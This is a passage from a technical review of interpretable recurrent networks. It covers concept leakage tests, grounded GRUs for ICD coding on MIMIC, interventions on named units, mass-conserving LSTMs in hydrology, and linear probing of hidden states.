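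Park ran this test on photographs from 100 categories, where chance accuracy is 1%. Two models that passed only yes-or-no concept values to the decision scored 1.0%. A model with correlated concepts scored 5.0%. Another model passed on continuous values and had learned its concepts from another AI system's similarity scores. It scored 65.3%, about as high as with the correct labels, so its decisions hardly depended on what the concepts meant.

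For this test, a grounded network needs a separate decision, such as the referral, that depends only on the grounded units. If the decision also depended on the control units, a high score might come from them instead. If the diagnoses are the only outputs, the researcher can scramble the labels of one rare diagnosis, retrain the network and check whether that diagnosis's unit now predicts other diagnoses. In either case the researcher is testing a retrained network, so a failure shows that the design and training allow leakage but does not measure how much leakage the original network has.

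*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works on the original model and needs no concept labels. The test rounds the model's own concept predictions to yes or no and passes them to the part of the model that makes the decision. Rounding doesn't change any of the yes-or-no answers, so a large drop in accuracy means the decision depended on the decimals.

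Their main benchmark consists of computer-generated pictures of two types of robot. When a standard concept model learned the concepts that determined the type, correcting all of them raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When the concept labels came from an image-recognition system, correcting the concepts lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own concept predictions caused a similar drop, so the corrections did harm mainly by removing leaked information.

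Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty. If the model scores both atrial fibrillation and heart failure at 0.45 for a note, rounding both to "no" discards a real reason for a referral. The tester should therefore compare the effect of the model's rounded answers with that of the true answers. In the robot benchmark, models trained on well-chosen concepts gained more from the true answers.

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

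Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training objective is flawed because it rewards a unit for predicting its concept but does not penalize it for encoding anything else. In principle, a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

In one experiment, the task was to recognize an object's shape, and the list of concepts left out its horizontal position. The internal values of an ordinary network removed 35.0% of the uncertainty about this position beyond what the true concepts revealed, and those of a concept bottleneck model removed 28.1%. The bottleneck model also retained some information about the vertical position, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

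Almudévar and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between each unit's value and a fixed target for its true concept. At the strongest setting, both leaks disappeared, but accuracy on the task fell from 99.9% to 24.9% because the listed concepts contain little information about shape. On bird photographs, where the concepts were informative, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%. The researchers regard the lost accuracy as evidence that the model had depended on information outside its concepts.

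Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper calls leakage *benign* if the model keeps the information that the decision requires and the concepts lack, and if whatever the decision requires about each concept stays in the part of the model that an intervention changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalizes wrong decisions when every concept has its true value.

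In a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. Both models recognized the concepts about equally well. The leaky model's accuracy also improved when users supplied true concept values. For each species, about 4.3 of its five most influential inputs were the same as in the model without leakage. Training without the additional loss reduced this overlap to 2.0.

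This is strong evidence that a model can use extra information and still respond to corrections. But this model stored the extra information in separate, unnamed numbers, much like the control units of a grounded network. The result supports letting a decision use control units when the list of concepts is short, but it gives no reason to store information about surgery in the atrial fibrillation unit. That unit is a single number, so a doctor who overwrites it also overwrites anything else it holds.

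*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a similar position, accepting well-controlled task leakage when the concepts are incomplete but treating leakage between concepts as always undesirable. This is a sensible rule for a grounded network, but it allows a side channel, so the named beliefs only partly explain the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain the correct answer either.

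### Leakage that disappears before the end

All these studies measure leakage after the model has processed its whole input, but a unit in a recurrent network can leak midway and return to the right value before the last word. Suppose the unit for a rare disease rises from 0 to 0.5 when the note mentions surgery, then falls back to 0 by the end. The final prediction is correct, and a leakage test on the final state would miss the leak. If the base rate is 0.3%, the rise changes the predicted probability only from 0.3% to 0.9%, so the calibration table might not reveal it either. But the control units read the raw value and can easily use a change from 0 to 0.5.

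The tester should therefore measure leakage in the raw values at several points, such as words 50, 200 and 800. At these points, a correct but uncertain belief can look like leakage. Suppose 60% of patients with heart failure have atrial fibrillation, compared with 10% of other patients. If the first 200 words show only whether the patient has heart failure, the atrial fibrillation unit should read 0.6 for patients with heart failure and 0.1 for the rest. The unit's value then fully identifies heart failure status, so the inter-concept score is high even though the unit is working properly.

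Checking calibration within groups helps distinguish the two cases. The tester makes one calibration table for patients with heart failure and another for those without. If the diagnosis holds in about 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, the evidence justifies the difference between the beliefs. If the frequencies are equal, the unit carries information that does not belong to its concept. The same check applies to a unit that settles at 0.80 for patients who had surgery and 0.70 for those who did not. Finding enough cases of a rare disease may take tens of thousands of notes.

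### Changing a unit by hand

After testing what a unit contains, researchers can intervene on its value to see whether the rest of the model uses it. In the network of Vani and colleagues, the readout formula guarantees that raising the atrial fibrillation unit after the last word raises the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation. It is more informative to change the unit earlier in the note, or to measure the effect on a different output, such as heart failure or the referral.

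The tester first has to choose a value. Setting the unit to exactly 1 corresponds to infinite log-odds, a level of certainty that the network never reaches in training. Solving the readout formula for $g$ gives the value for any desired probability $p$:

$$g = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - b\right]\right)$$

If $b$ is −1, a probability of 95% requires a value of 0.96. Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem, and according to Almudévar and colleagues, the usual solution is to use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the values the unit normally takes.

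Recurrence adds a difficulty of its own, because the next word updates the value that the tester has just set. Suppose the tester sets the unit to 1 (a round number for easy arithmetic), and at the next word the update gate is 0.7 and the candidate is −0.5. The new value is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-0.5) = -0.05$$

One word has erased the correction. The table continues the example with the same gate and candidate at every word, for a unit that would otherwise have started at −0.4:

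| | No intervention | Set once | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the intervention | −0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One word later | −0.47 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| Two words later | −0.49 | −0.37 | 1.00 |
| Three words later | −0.50 | −0.46 | 1.00 |

In a real network, the gate and the candidate would also respond to the correction. If the update gate stays near zero, the correction can last for hundreds of words.

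Setting a unit once is like inserting one piece of evidence at that word, which later text can overrule, so it is the right test of how the network combines new evidence with old. Holding the unit fixed means writing the same value back after every word. This suits a doctor who knows from another source that the patient has atrial fibrillation and wants the model to treat the diagnosis as settled. However, the trace then no longer shows the model's belief, and the control units may receive combinations that never occurred in training, such as a firm belief in a diagnosis that the text repeatedly contradicts.

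In both versions, related outputs should move in the expected direction and unrelated ones should barely move. These changes can be compared with the effect of an equally large change to a randomly chosen unit. If fixing the atrial fibrillation unit does not change the referral, the referral probably depends on information from the control units. If setting units to their correct values makes the decisions worse, leakage is the likely cause. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak.

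A correction that has disappeared from its unit may also persist elsewhere in the hidden state. Chen and Liu (2026) studied this in *Compact but Moving*, using a recurrent *world model*, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. Their network simulated two moving objects with a hidden state of 192 numbers. They changed the state once, along four directions that alter an object's velocity, then let the network run for 12 steps without new observations.

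After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the correction, measured by squared length, still lay along the original four directions, depending on which of three trained copies they used. To predict where the rest had gone, they multiplied the correction by a series of matrices:

$$\delta_k \approx J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta_0$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the original correction and $\delta_k$ is the difference it makes after $k$ steps. Each matrix $J$ contains the rates at which small changes in the current state alter the next one. When moved forward in this way, the four directions contained 86.9% to 97.4% of the correction after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve. When Chen and Liu restarted the network with the predicted correction, much of the effect on the objects' future movement remained. An LSTM behaved similarly.

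The world model had no grounded units and received no new input after the correction, so its figures do not apply to hospital notes. The mechanism could still operate there. The atrial fibrillation unit could return to its old value within a few words while the control units keep a trace of the correction and still influence the referral. A tester who looked only at the named unit would wrongly conclude that the correction had no lasting effect. A safer test is to run the rest of the note with and without the correction and compare every output and the control units at each step.

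### An acceptance checklist

The tester should set the limits for each check before seeing the results, because with thousands of units, some will look good or bad by chance. A few bad units don't necessarily make the whole network unusable. The hospital can hide their traces from clinicians, as long as no decision depends on them.

| Check | Accept if | A pass does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking at 50, 200 and 800 words and at the end | Notes with the concept usually score above notes without it | Wrong probabilities |
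| Calibration at the same points | The gap is within the limit in every probability range that clinicians will act on | Other information in the unit |
| Calibration within groups, such as patients with and without heart failure | The gap is within the limit in each group | Errors in groups that nobody checked |
| Leakage scores on raw values at the same points | Justified uncertainty explains any excess | Information spread over many units |
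| Scrambled concept labels, with a decision that reads only grounded units | The decision falls to chance | Leakage in the network trained on correct labels |
| Rounded answers | Accuracy drops little, and the true answers help more than the model's own | Leakage that the decision does not use |
| Unit set once, at several places in the note | Related outputs move as expected and unrelated ones barely move | A different response at other places |
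| Unit held fixed to the end | The decision follows the corrected value | A copy of the old belief in the control units |

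## What grounding does to accuracy and model size

Named units make the hidden state much wider and limit what the network can do with it. On hospital notes, the grounded network was more accurate than the ordinary GRUs that Vani and colleagues compared it with, but the advantage mostly disappeared on a larger dataset of shorter texts.

### Counting the weights

Suppose a network has $L$ grounded units, $C$ control units and word vectors of length $E$. In each of the matrices $Z$, $R$ and $W$, the semi-diagonal update leaves $1 + C + E$ weights in a grounded unit's row, where the 1 is for its own old value, and $L + C + E$ in a control unit's row. The total for the three matrices is

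$$N = 3\left[L(1+C+E) + C(L+C+E)\right]$$

With 5,000 labels, 128 control units and word vectors of length 192, this gives

$$N = 3\left[5000 \times 321 + 128 \times 5320\right] = 6{,}857{,}880$$

If every unit could take input from every other unit, all 5,128 rows would have 5,320 weights, and the total would be about 81.8 million. The extra 75 million weights would all be direct connections between grounded units. These figures exclude about 20,000 constants and the word vectors, which the other neural networks also need.

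Each additional diagnosis adds 1,347 weights to the semi-diagonal network, regardless of how many diagnoses are already on the list. In the unrestricted network, the 5,001st diagnosis would add more than 31,000 weights.

To test whether any gain came simply from having more weights, Vani and colleagues also trained an ordinary GRU with the same number of parameters, which they report as having 846 hidden units. Its three matrices contain 3 × 846 × 1,038 weights and its output layer contains 5,000 × 846, for a total of 6.86 million, which is within 0.1% of the formula's result. For 4,000 labels they used 793 units, and the GRU's count and the formula's both come to about 5.5 million.

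The agreement also confirms that the control units read all the grounded units, as the formula assumes. If they didn't, the grounded network would have only 4.94 million weights, and the matching GRU would need about 655 units instead of 846.

The grounded network does about 2.6 times as many multiplications per word as the 846-unit GRU, although the two are the same size. The grounded network uses all its weights at every word, while the GRU uses its large output layer only once, after the last word. Compared with a 128-unit GRU, the grounded network does about 56 times as many multiplications per word. If the 846-unit GRU has to give a running estimate for every diagnosis, its output layer must also run at every word, and the 2.6-fold difference disappears.

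### Scores on hospital notes and programming questions

The experiments used two collections of discharge summaries, MIMIC-II and its successor MIMIC-III, and a set of questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. For the questions, the network had to predict the tags the asker had chosen, such as the name of a programming language.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

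$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the network assigned. On MIMIC-III, the one-way grounded network had a precision of 0.653 and a recall of 0.350, for an F1 of 0.456. For an average note, it assigned about 8.5 billing codes, of which 5.6 were correct, and missed about ten that it should have assigned. Some of the codes counted as wrong may have been right, because the billing codes used to score the network are incomplete.

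*Micro* F1 pools the predictions for all labels, so common labels dominate. *Macro* F1 is the average of the scores for each label, so a disease with five patients counts as much as hypertension. In an example from *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, a system that predicts the 500 most common codes perfectly and ignores the other 8,400 or so would have a micro F1 of 0.842 but a macro F1 of only 0.052.

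The lower part of this table gives micro F1:

| | MIMIC-II | MIMIC-III | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 18,822 | 36,998 | 365,192 |
| Average length in words | 1,410 | 1,720 | 191 |
| Possible labels | 7,042 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Labels per text | 36.7 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| **Logistic regression** | 0.523 | 0.432 | 0.495 |
| **GRU, 128 units** | 0.512 | 0.400 | 0.552 |
| **GRU, same size as grounded network** | Not reported | 0.384 | 0.545 |
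| **Grounded, 128 control units** | 0.580 | 0.456 | 0.539 |
| **Bidirectional GRU** | 0.485 | 0.382 | 0.554 |
| **Bidirectional grounded** | 0.578 | 0.464 | 0.560 |

On MIMIC-III, the ordinary GRU scored 0.351 with 64 units, 0.400 with 128 and 0.384 with 846, so extra weights alone did not help beyond 128 units. The grounded network has as many weights as the 846-unit GRU but scored 0.072 higher, so its design makes better use of them.

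This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the large GRU, which could have needed different training settings from the small one. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* searched for the best size of a bidirectional GRU on MIMIC-III, between 32 and 512 units, and chose 512. On MIMIC-II, no GRU matches the grounded network in size, so the gain of 0.068 over the 128-unit GRU could partly reflect the grounded network's greater size.

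On Stack Overflow, the one-way grounded network scored lower than all the ordinary GRUs. The bidirectional version had the highest score, but by only 0.006. Vani and colleagues report one score per network and no error bars, and a difference this small could come from the random weights at the start of training. They emphasize that the grounded networks did better than the GRUs on the eight highest-scored tags. For the bidirectional network, the gain is 0.016 correct tags per question.

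### Where simpler models do better

F1 depends on the cut-off above which a network assigns a label. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this by lowering the cut-off step by step and averaging the precision over all levels of recall. The area under the ROC curve is the ranking measure that Lipton and colleagues used. The last column below counts the correct codes among the eight that the model scored highest, as in a program that suggests codes to a human coder. All the figures are for MIMIC-III:

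| | Macro F1 | Macro precision-recall area | Macro ROC area | Correct in top eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.063 | 0.156 | 0.780 | 4.9 |
| GRU, 64 units | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.885 | 4.2 |
| GRU, 128 units | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.876 | 4.6 |
| GRU, 846 units | 0.059 | 0.090 | 0.839 | 4.2 |
| Grounded, 128 control units | 0.072 | 0.119 | 0.857 | 5.0 |
| Bidirectional grounded | 0.074 | 0.131 | 0.872 | 5.1 |

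Logistic regression has the highest macro precision-recall area, with 0.156 against 0.131 for the best grounded network. This much simpler method ignores word order and adds up a weight for each word in the note. Vani and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each code, with settings tuned for that code. For a rare disease, one or two distinctive words may be the only evidence, and a classifier that relies only on those words raises few false alarms.

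The same method has the lowest ROC area, probably because its training sets most word weights to exactly zero, so many notes without the distinctive words get nearly the same score and it cannot rank them. The smallest GRU has the highest ROC area in the table, although it finds the fewest correct codes. A hospital should therefore choose its measure before comparing models. The grounded network was slightly better than logistic regression for suggesting codes to a human coder, but worse for finding rare diagnoses with few false alarms.

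The supplement to the 2017 paper lists another one-way grounded network, GRNN-128b, without describing how it differs. Its micro F1 on MIMIC-III was 0.373, lower than the 128-unit GRU's. But it had 4.7 correct codes in its top eight and a macro ROC area of 0.899, higher than any other model's. It evidently ranked codes well but assigned too few, with a recall of 0.254. So the gain in F1 depends on details of the setup as well as grounding.

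### Which part of the design helps

Vani and colleagues found that removing the control units always made the network worse. Removing the semi-diagonal restriction made it overfit and fail on new notes when the list of labels was long. This is plausible because the unrestricted network would have about 2,200 weights for every training note in MIMIC-III, compared with 185 for the restricted one. They give no scores for either experiment, so the size of the effects is unknown.

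A further comparison used an adapted version of the recurrent entity network of Henaff and colleagues, with six entities for all 5,000 codes. Each entity could follow a cluster of related codes, and each code drew on the entities most relevant to it. The network took several days to train and performed similarly to the ordinary GRUs or worse. Dedicated memory apparently helps little when thousands of labels share six entities.

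Another variant tested whether the bidirectional grounded network's scores come from the way it combines the two directions. In this variant, an ordinary GRU received the output of a backward GRU as extra input, as the grounded network does. It scored 0.312 on MIMIC-III, against 0.382 for a standard bidirectional GRU, and also did worse on the other two datasets, so the arrangement does not explain the grounded network's scores.

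The grounded network has a named unit for each label and far fewer connections between units than a GRU. Sparse connections can help by themselves, and Vani and colleagues cite a study of music in which networks with diagonal matrices outperformed those with full ones. A network with the same sparse layout but unnamed units would show how much of the gain comes from the names, but that comparison is missing. Such a network could not be the same size, because it would also need an output layer with about 25.6 million weights.

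The grounded network did better than the ordinary one when both were trained on 20% (about 7,400 notes), 40% and 60% of MIMIC-III, and its lead was larger with less data. On MIMIC-II, its advantage was greatest for labels that occur between a few dozen and a few hundred times in the training notes. The rarest labels may have too few examples to train any network, while the most common ones have enough for an ordinary GRU.

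Grounding therefore seems to help when there are thousands of labels, long texts and only tens of thousands of examples. An ordinary 128-unit GRU has to compress its evidence about all 5,000 diagnoses into 128 numbers. The grounded network has a separate place for each diagnosis and does not have to learn from limited data which unit should store what. With hundreds of thousands of short questions and about three tags each, a GRU can learn a good arrangement, and a fixed one may hinder it. On Stack Overflow, the one-way grounded network's macro F1 was 0.153, compared with 0.204 for the GRU of equal size. But the datasets differ in size, text length, subject and number of labels, and only the experiment with portions of MIMIC-III isolates the effect of the amount of data.

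### The price of conserving mass

The mass-conserving LSTM imposes a different kind of constraint, and hydrologists have tested it much more often. Hoedt and colleagues compared it with an ordinary LSTM on 447 river catchments in the United States. They trained each network on nine years of daily weather and river flow from all the catchments together, and tested it on ten earlier years. The usual measure is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

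$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_t$ is the measured flow on day $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

Averaging the predictions of ten networks gave a median NSE across catchments of 0.744 with mass conservation and 0.763 without it. Single networks reached 0.726 and 0.737. Conservation therefore lowered the median NSE by 0.01 to 0.02, but the mass-conserving networks still scored well above the best traditional model in the comparison, which also conserves water and reached 0.676. On the highest 2% of flows, the mass-conserving networks were slightly better, underestimating the volume by 14.7% compared with 15.7% for the networks without conservation.

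The mass-conserving network has half as many memory cells as the LSTM, 64 instead of 128, but its equations imply about five times as many weights, about 410,000 compared with about 82,000. It needs more weights because every day it calculates a new 64 × 64 matrix that moves water between cells, and each entry depends on the weather, the catchment's characteristics and the current contents of all the cells. Even when both networks had 64 cells, it took almost five times as long as the LSTM on an ordinary processor and twice as long on a graphics card.

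Later studies confirmed that the overall loss of accuracy is small, but they did not confirm the advantage for floods. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, trained both networks only on years without a large flood and tested them on years with one, in 498 catchments. The mass-conserving network did worse than the LSTM in the flood years, although both did better than the traditional models. The journal has since published a correction to the article.

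Errors in the rainfall data could explain why enforcing mass conservation reduces accuracy. If a weather product reports 10% too much rain, an ordinary LSTM can learn to discount it, but a mass-conserving network must account for the extra water. The hydrologist Keith Beven had suggested that such errors might explain why traditional models do worse than LSTMs. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested this in 530 catchments with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. Daymet probably overstates rainfall in the eastern United States. With Daymet, the LSTM had the better fit in 323 catchments and the mass-conserving network in 208. With NLDAS, the mass-conserving network had the better fit in 282 and the LSTM in 249. These counts use another measure of fit, which combines correlation, bias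 and variability. Conservation explained little of the gap between the networks and the traditional model, whose median NSE with Daymet was 0.65, compared with 0.76 and 0.77 for the two networks.

More recent results depend on how the networks are trained. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, studied a single snowy watershed in Colorado. The mass-conserving network was worse than the LSTM when they trained both on this watershed alone, and better when they trained both on many catchments:

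| Comparison | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Hoedt and colleagues, average of ten networks | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| Frame and colleagues, Daymet rainfall | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Frame and colleagues, NLDAS rainfall | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Wang and colleagues, trained on one watershed | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues, trained on many catchments | 0.76 | 0.80 |

This does not fit the rule that constraints help most when data are scarce, but the 2023 preprint *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network* does support it. With three years of training data per catchment, enforcing water balance made the results more stable in 85% of catchments. A referee objected that LSTMs trained on one catchment at a time are already weak, so a constraint can improve them more.

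Snow seems to be particularly difficult for mass-conserving models. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) compared very small models in 513 catchments and found that an LSTM with five cells did better than mass-conserving models in snowy regions. Wang and colleagues also examined a mass-conserving network that follows the water on a map grid. It predicted flow at the watershed's outlet well, with an NSE of 0.76, but its stored water did not match the snow on the ground. The network removed much of the winter snow through the "trash cell", which is meant for evaporation and other losses. Flow through the trash cell peaked around February, while the real snow kept building up until about April.

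The mass-conservation constraint works best when it is exactly true, as it is for addition. Hoedt and colleagues trained networks to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 100, then tested them on sequences of 1,000. The ordinary LSTM's mean squared error rose from 0.008 to 0.727, while the mass-conserving LSTM's rose only from 0.004 to 0.009. The constraint is less accurate for rainfall data because gauges miss some of the rain. The semi-diagonal update makes a weaker assumption, that diagnoses can influence one another through a small shared memory, which may be why it helped on both hospital datasets.

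### Medical coding since 2017

The grounded network's scores are now mainly of historical interest. A year later, *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* introduced a convolutional network, which examines short overlapping runs of words instead of carrying a state through the note. For each code, it gives the most weight to the most relevant passages. It reached a micro F1 of 0.539 on all 8,922 codes in MIMIC-III, compared with 0.417 for a bidirectional GRU. The study did not compare it directly with the grounded network because that network had been tested on only 5,000 codes. The grounded network's gain over the bidirectional GRU in its own study was 0.082, compared with 0.122 for the convolutional network.

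Comparisons across papers are unreliable. Logistic regression scored 0.432 in the 2017 experiments and 0.272 in the 2018 ones, a difference larger than the gain from grounding. The longer list of codes can explain only part of this difference, because the additional codes are rare and have little effect on micro F1. Most of the difference probably comes from how carefully each team tuned the method.

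Coding systems now build on language models already trained on large amounts of text. According to *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026), the standard practice is to train such a model further on notes with known codes. The tests have also grown, and *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), which studies models that write out the codes as text, uses 8,929 codes from MIMIC-III and 16,155 from the newer MIMIC-IV. Rare codes remain a separate research problem, and *CoLa-ICD* (2026) describes a system designed for them.

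In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), further training on artificial clinical notes raised the F1 of the open model Llama 3-70B on exact diagnosis codes from 0.180 to 0.704. When the model also had to locate the evidence in the note, the score was 0.629. The test notes were artificial too, so these figures are not comparable with the grounded network's 0.456. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) warns that even results on real MIMIC notes may not carry over to other hospitals, because documentation and coding habits differ.

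A hospital that only wants codes for finished notes therefore has little reason to use the 2017 network. Newer systems can also highlight the passage that supports a code, which was part of the appeal of the grounded trace. But a highlighted passage does not show how the estimate for a diagnosis changed over the course of the note. To see that, a user still needs a state that can be read at every word.

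## Reading an ordinary recurrent network afterwards with probes

An ordinary recurrent network also has a state after each word, and a probe can estimate a concept from each state without changing the network. A team with a trained GRU can therefore try probing before it builds anything new.

### How to train a probe

The researcher runs the trained network over a set of texts with its weights frozen, and saves the hidden state at each step together with the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual linear probe is

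$$\hat{y}_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

For a measured quantity such as soil moisture, the researcher leaves out the σ. Training the probe adjusts only the constant $b$ and the vector $w$, which has one weight for each hidden unit. The prediction rises as the hidden state moves in the direction of $w$.

For a GRU with 128 units, each probe has 129 numbers to learn. The average code in MIMIC-III applies to only about 118 of the training notes, so even a probe this small could fit chance patterns. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights to reduce this risk.

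All the hidden states from one text must go in the same set, either training or test. The hidden states at words 500 and 501 of a text are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can score well by recognizing the text.

A good score on new texts still leaves open whether the network worked out the concept or the probe did. If the input includes blood glucose, for example, a diabetes probe may succeed just because the hidden state contains a copy of the latest reading. Several controls help to separate the two:

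| Control | A result that should worry the researcher |
|---|---|
| Train the same probe on the raw input | It does as well as on the hidden state |
| Probe an untrained network of the same design | It does as well as on the trained network |
| Shuffle the labels between texts, or shift them in time | The score barely falls |
| Change the state along a random direction of equal length | The output changes as much as it does along the probe's direction |

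Keeping the probe simple also helps, because a large neural network used as a probe could calculate the concept itself.

### Running totals and singular verbs

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used probes to find out how a network does arithmetic. They trained GRUs with 15 hidden units to read an expression one symbol at a time and give its value. A recursive method would work out each bracket separately and combine the results when a bracket closes. A cumulative method would keep a running total for the whole expression and remember whether to add or subtract the next number. For 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), the two methods store different values:

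| After reading | Recursive method | Cumulative method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| The last bracket | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the cumulative and recursive values from the hidden state of their best GRU. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probes' outputs had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another probe predicted with 93% accuracy whether the next number should be added or subtracted.

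This is strong evidence against the recursive method, but the GRU did not follow the cumulative one exactly. The probes did badly when the brackets were nested on the right, as in 5 − (2 − (3 + 7)). These expressions should be easy with the cumulative method, because it never has to recall an earlier sign. The probe's trace also changed gradually at every symbol, whereas the true running total jumps at each number and does not change in between.

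Hupkes and colleagues also looked at single units. Two of them changed sharply whenever the sign switched, but the output layer gave almost no weight to one of them. Someone who judged the units only by their traces could easily have picked the wrong one.

The direction that represents a concept may change over the course of a longer text. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units in *Under the Hood*. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model should assign a higher probability to "suggests" than to "suggest", so it has to retain the information that the subject is singular. Probes on the second layer's memory cell recovered the subject's number with 91% accuracy in sentences where the model gave the right verb the higher probability, and 65% where it gave the wrong one the higher probability.

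They then trained a separate probe for each position between the subject and the verb, and tested every probe at every position. Probes trained at the subject did poorly a few words later, while those trained in the middle of the sentence worked well at one another's positions. The LSTM apparently stores the subject's number in one form at the noun and in another between the noun and the verb. If a user fitted a probe at one position and plotted its output for the whole sentence, the information might seem to disappear even though the LSTM still stored it in another form. A grounded network has the same readout at every word, so training on partial texts can keep the information in one place.

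To test whether the model uses what the probes found, Giulianelli and colleagues paused it just after the subject and changed its state slightly to reduce the probe's error. For a logistic probe with the usual cross-entropy loss, their step size of 0.5 gives

$$h' = h + 0.5\,(y-\hat{y})\,w$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The model then read the rest of the sentence normally. Its accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense sentences with the same grammar.

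The test set had only 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so these gains amount to 3 and 18 more correct verbs, respectively. The method also needs the correct answer for each sentence, so it could not repair a model in everyday use. Still, a small change at the subject affected the choice of verb several words later, which suggests that the model uses this information.

### Concepts that the task needs

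A network trained for one purpose may have to track other things to achieve it. In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM to predict river flow in 669 British catchments from the weather and fixed features of the land. The training data included no soil moisture or snow depth. They then fitted linear probes to the LSTM's 64 memory cells, using the same probe weights for all catchments.

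As controls, they paired the cells with the soil moisture of a different catchment, or shifted the data by 180 days. These are the correlations between the probe's output and soil moisture:

| Soil depth | Correct pairing | Different catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

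Much of the apparent success comes from weather that catchments share, since even the wrong catchment gives a correlation of about 0.7. The gap of 0.14 to 0.16 is evidence of local information. Neither control tests how well a probe could do from the recent weather alone, without the LSTM.

The soil moisture values also come from a physical model, not from instruments in the ground. The probe's median correlation with satellite estimates was 0.64. The two soil moisture products had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so the probe's lower score may be due as much to the satellite data as to the LSTM.

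The probe tracked the rises and falls in soil moisture but could not distinguish a generally wet catchment from a dry one. Giving each catchment its own constant mostly corrected this. A mass-conserving LSTM does not have this problem with units, because its cells hold amounts of water.

The snow result shows that a probe can miss a rare concept. In the 33 catchments with substantial snowfall, the median correlation was 0.84. (Lees and colleagues describe this as 84% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.84 corresponds to about 71%.) When they trained the snow probe on all 669 catchments, every weight shrank to zero and the probe detected no snow signal, even though the LSTM was the same. A probe for a rare diagnosis could fail in the same way even if the hidden state contained the information.

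If the task does not need a concept, the information may fade during training. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five kinds of recurrent network to play small games in which the player sees only part of the situation. In one game, a sign at the start of a long corridor shows which way to turn for the treasure at the far end. The rules of such a game determine the correct belief at every step:

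$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the old probability of situation $s$, $T$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the new observation $o'$ in $s'$.

Lambrechts and colleagues used a separate neural network to estimate the mutual information between the hidden state and this belief. With a corridor of length 50, the networks that played best reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the highest score. They then added quantities that drifted at random and were irrelevant to the game. As training went on, the GRU's hidden state held more information about the maze and less about these quantities.

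However, with four irrelevant quantities, the state still held more bits about them than about the maze, because they varied so much. The method also gives only a number of bits, not a readout that a person could follow step by step.

Researchers may hope to probe a medical network for conditions it was not trained to predict. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, studied a three-layer recurrent network that used hourly hospital data to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They defined a concept by choosing patients who showed it and similar patients who did not. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups using the network's hidden states. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, gave a concept direction $v$.

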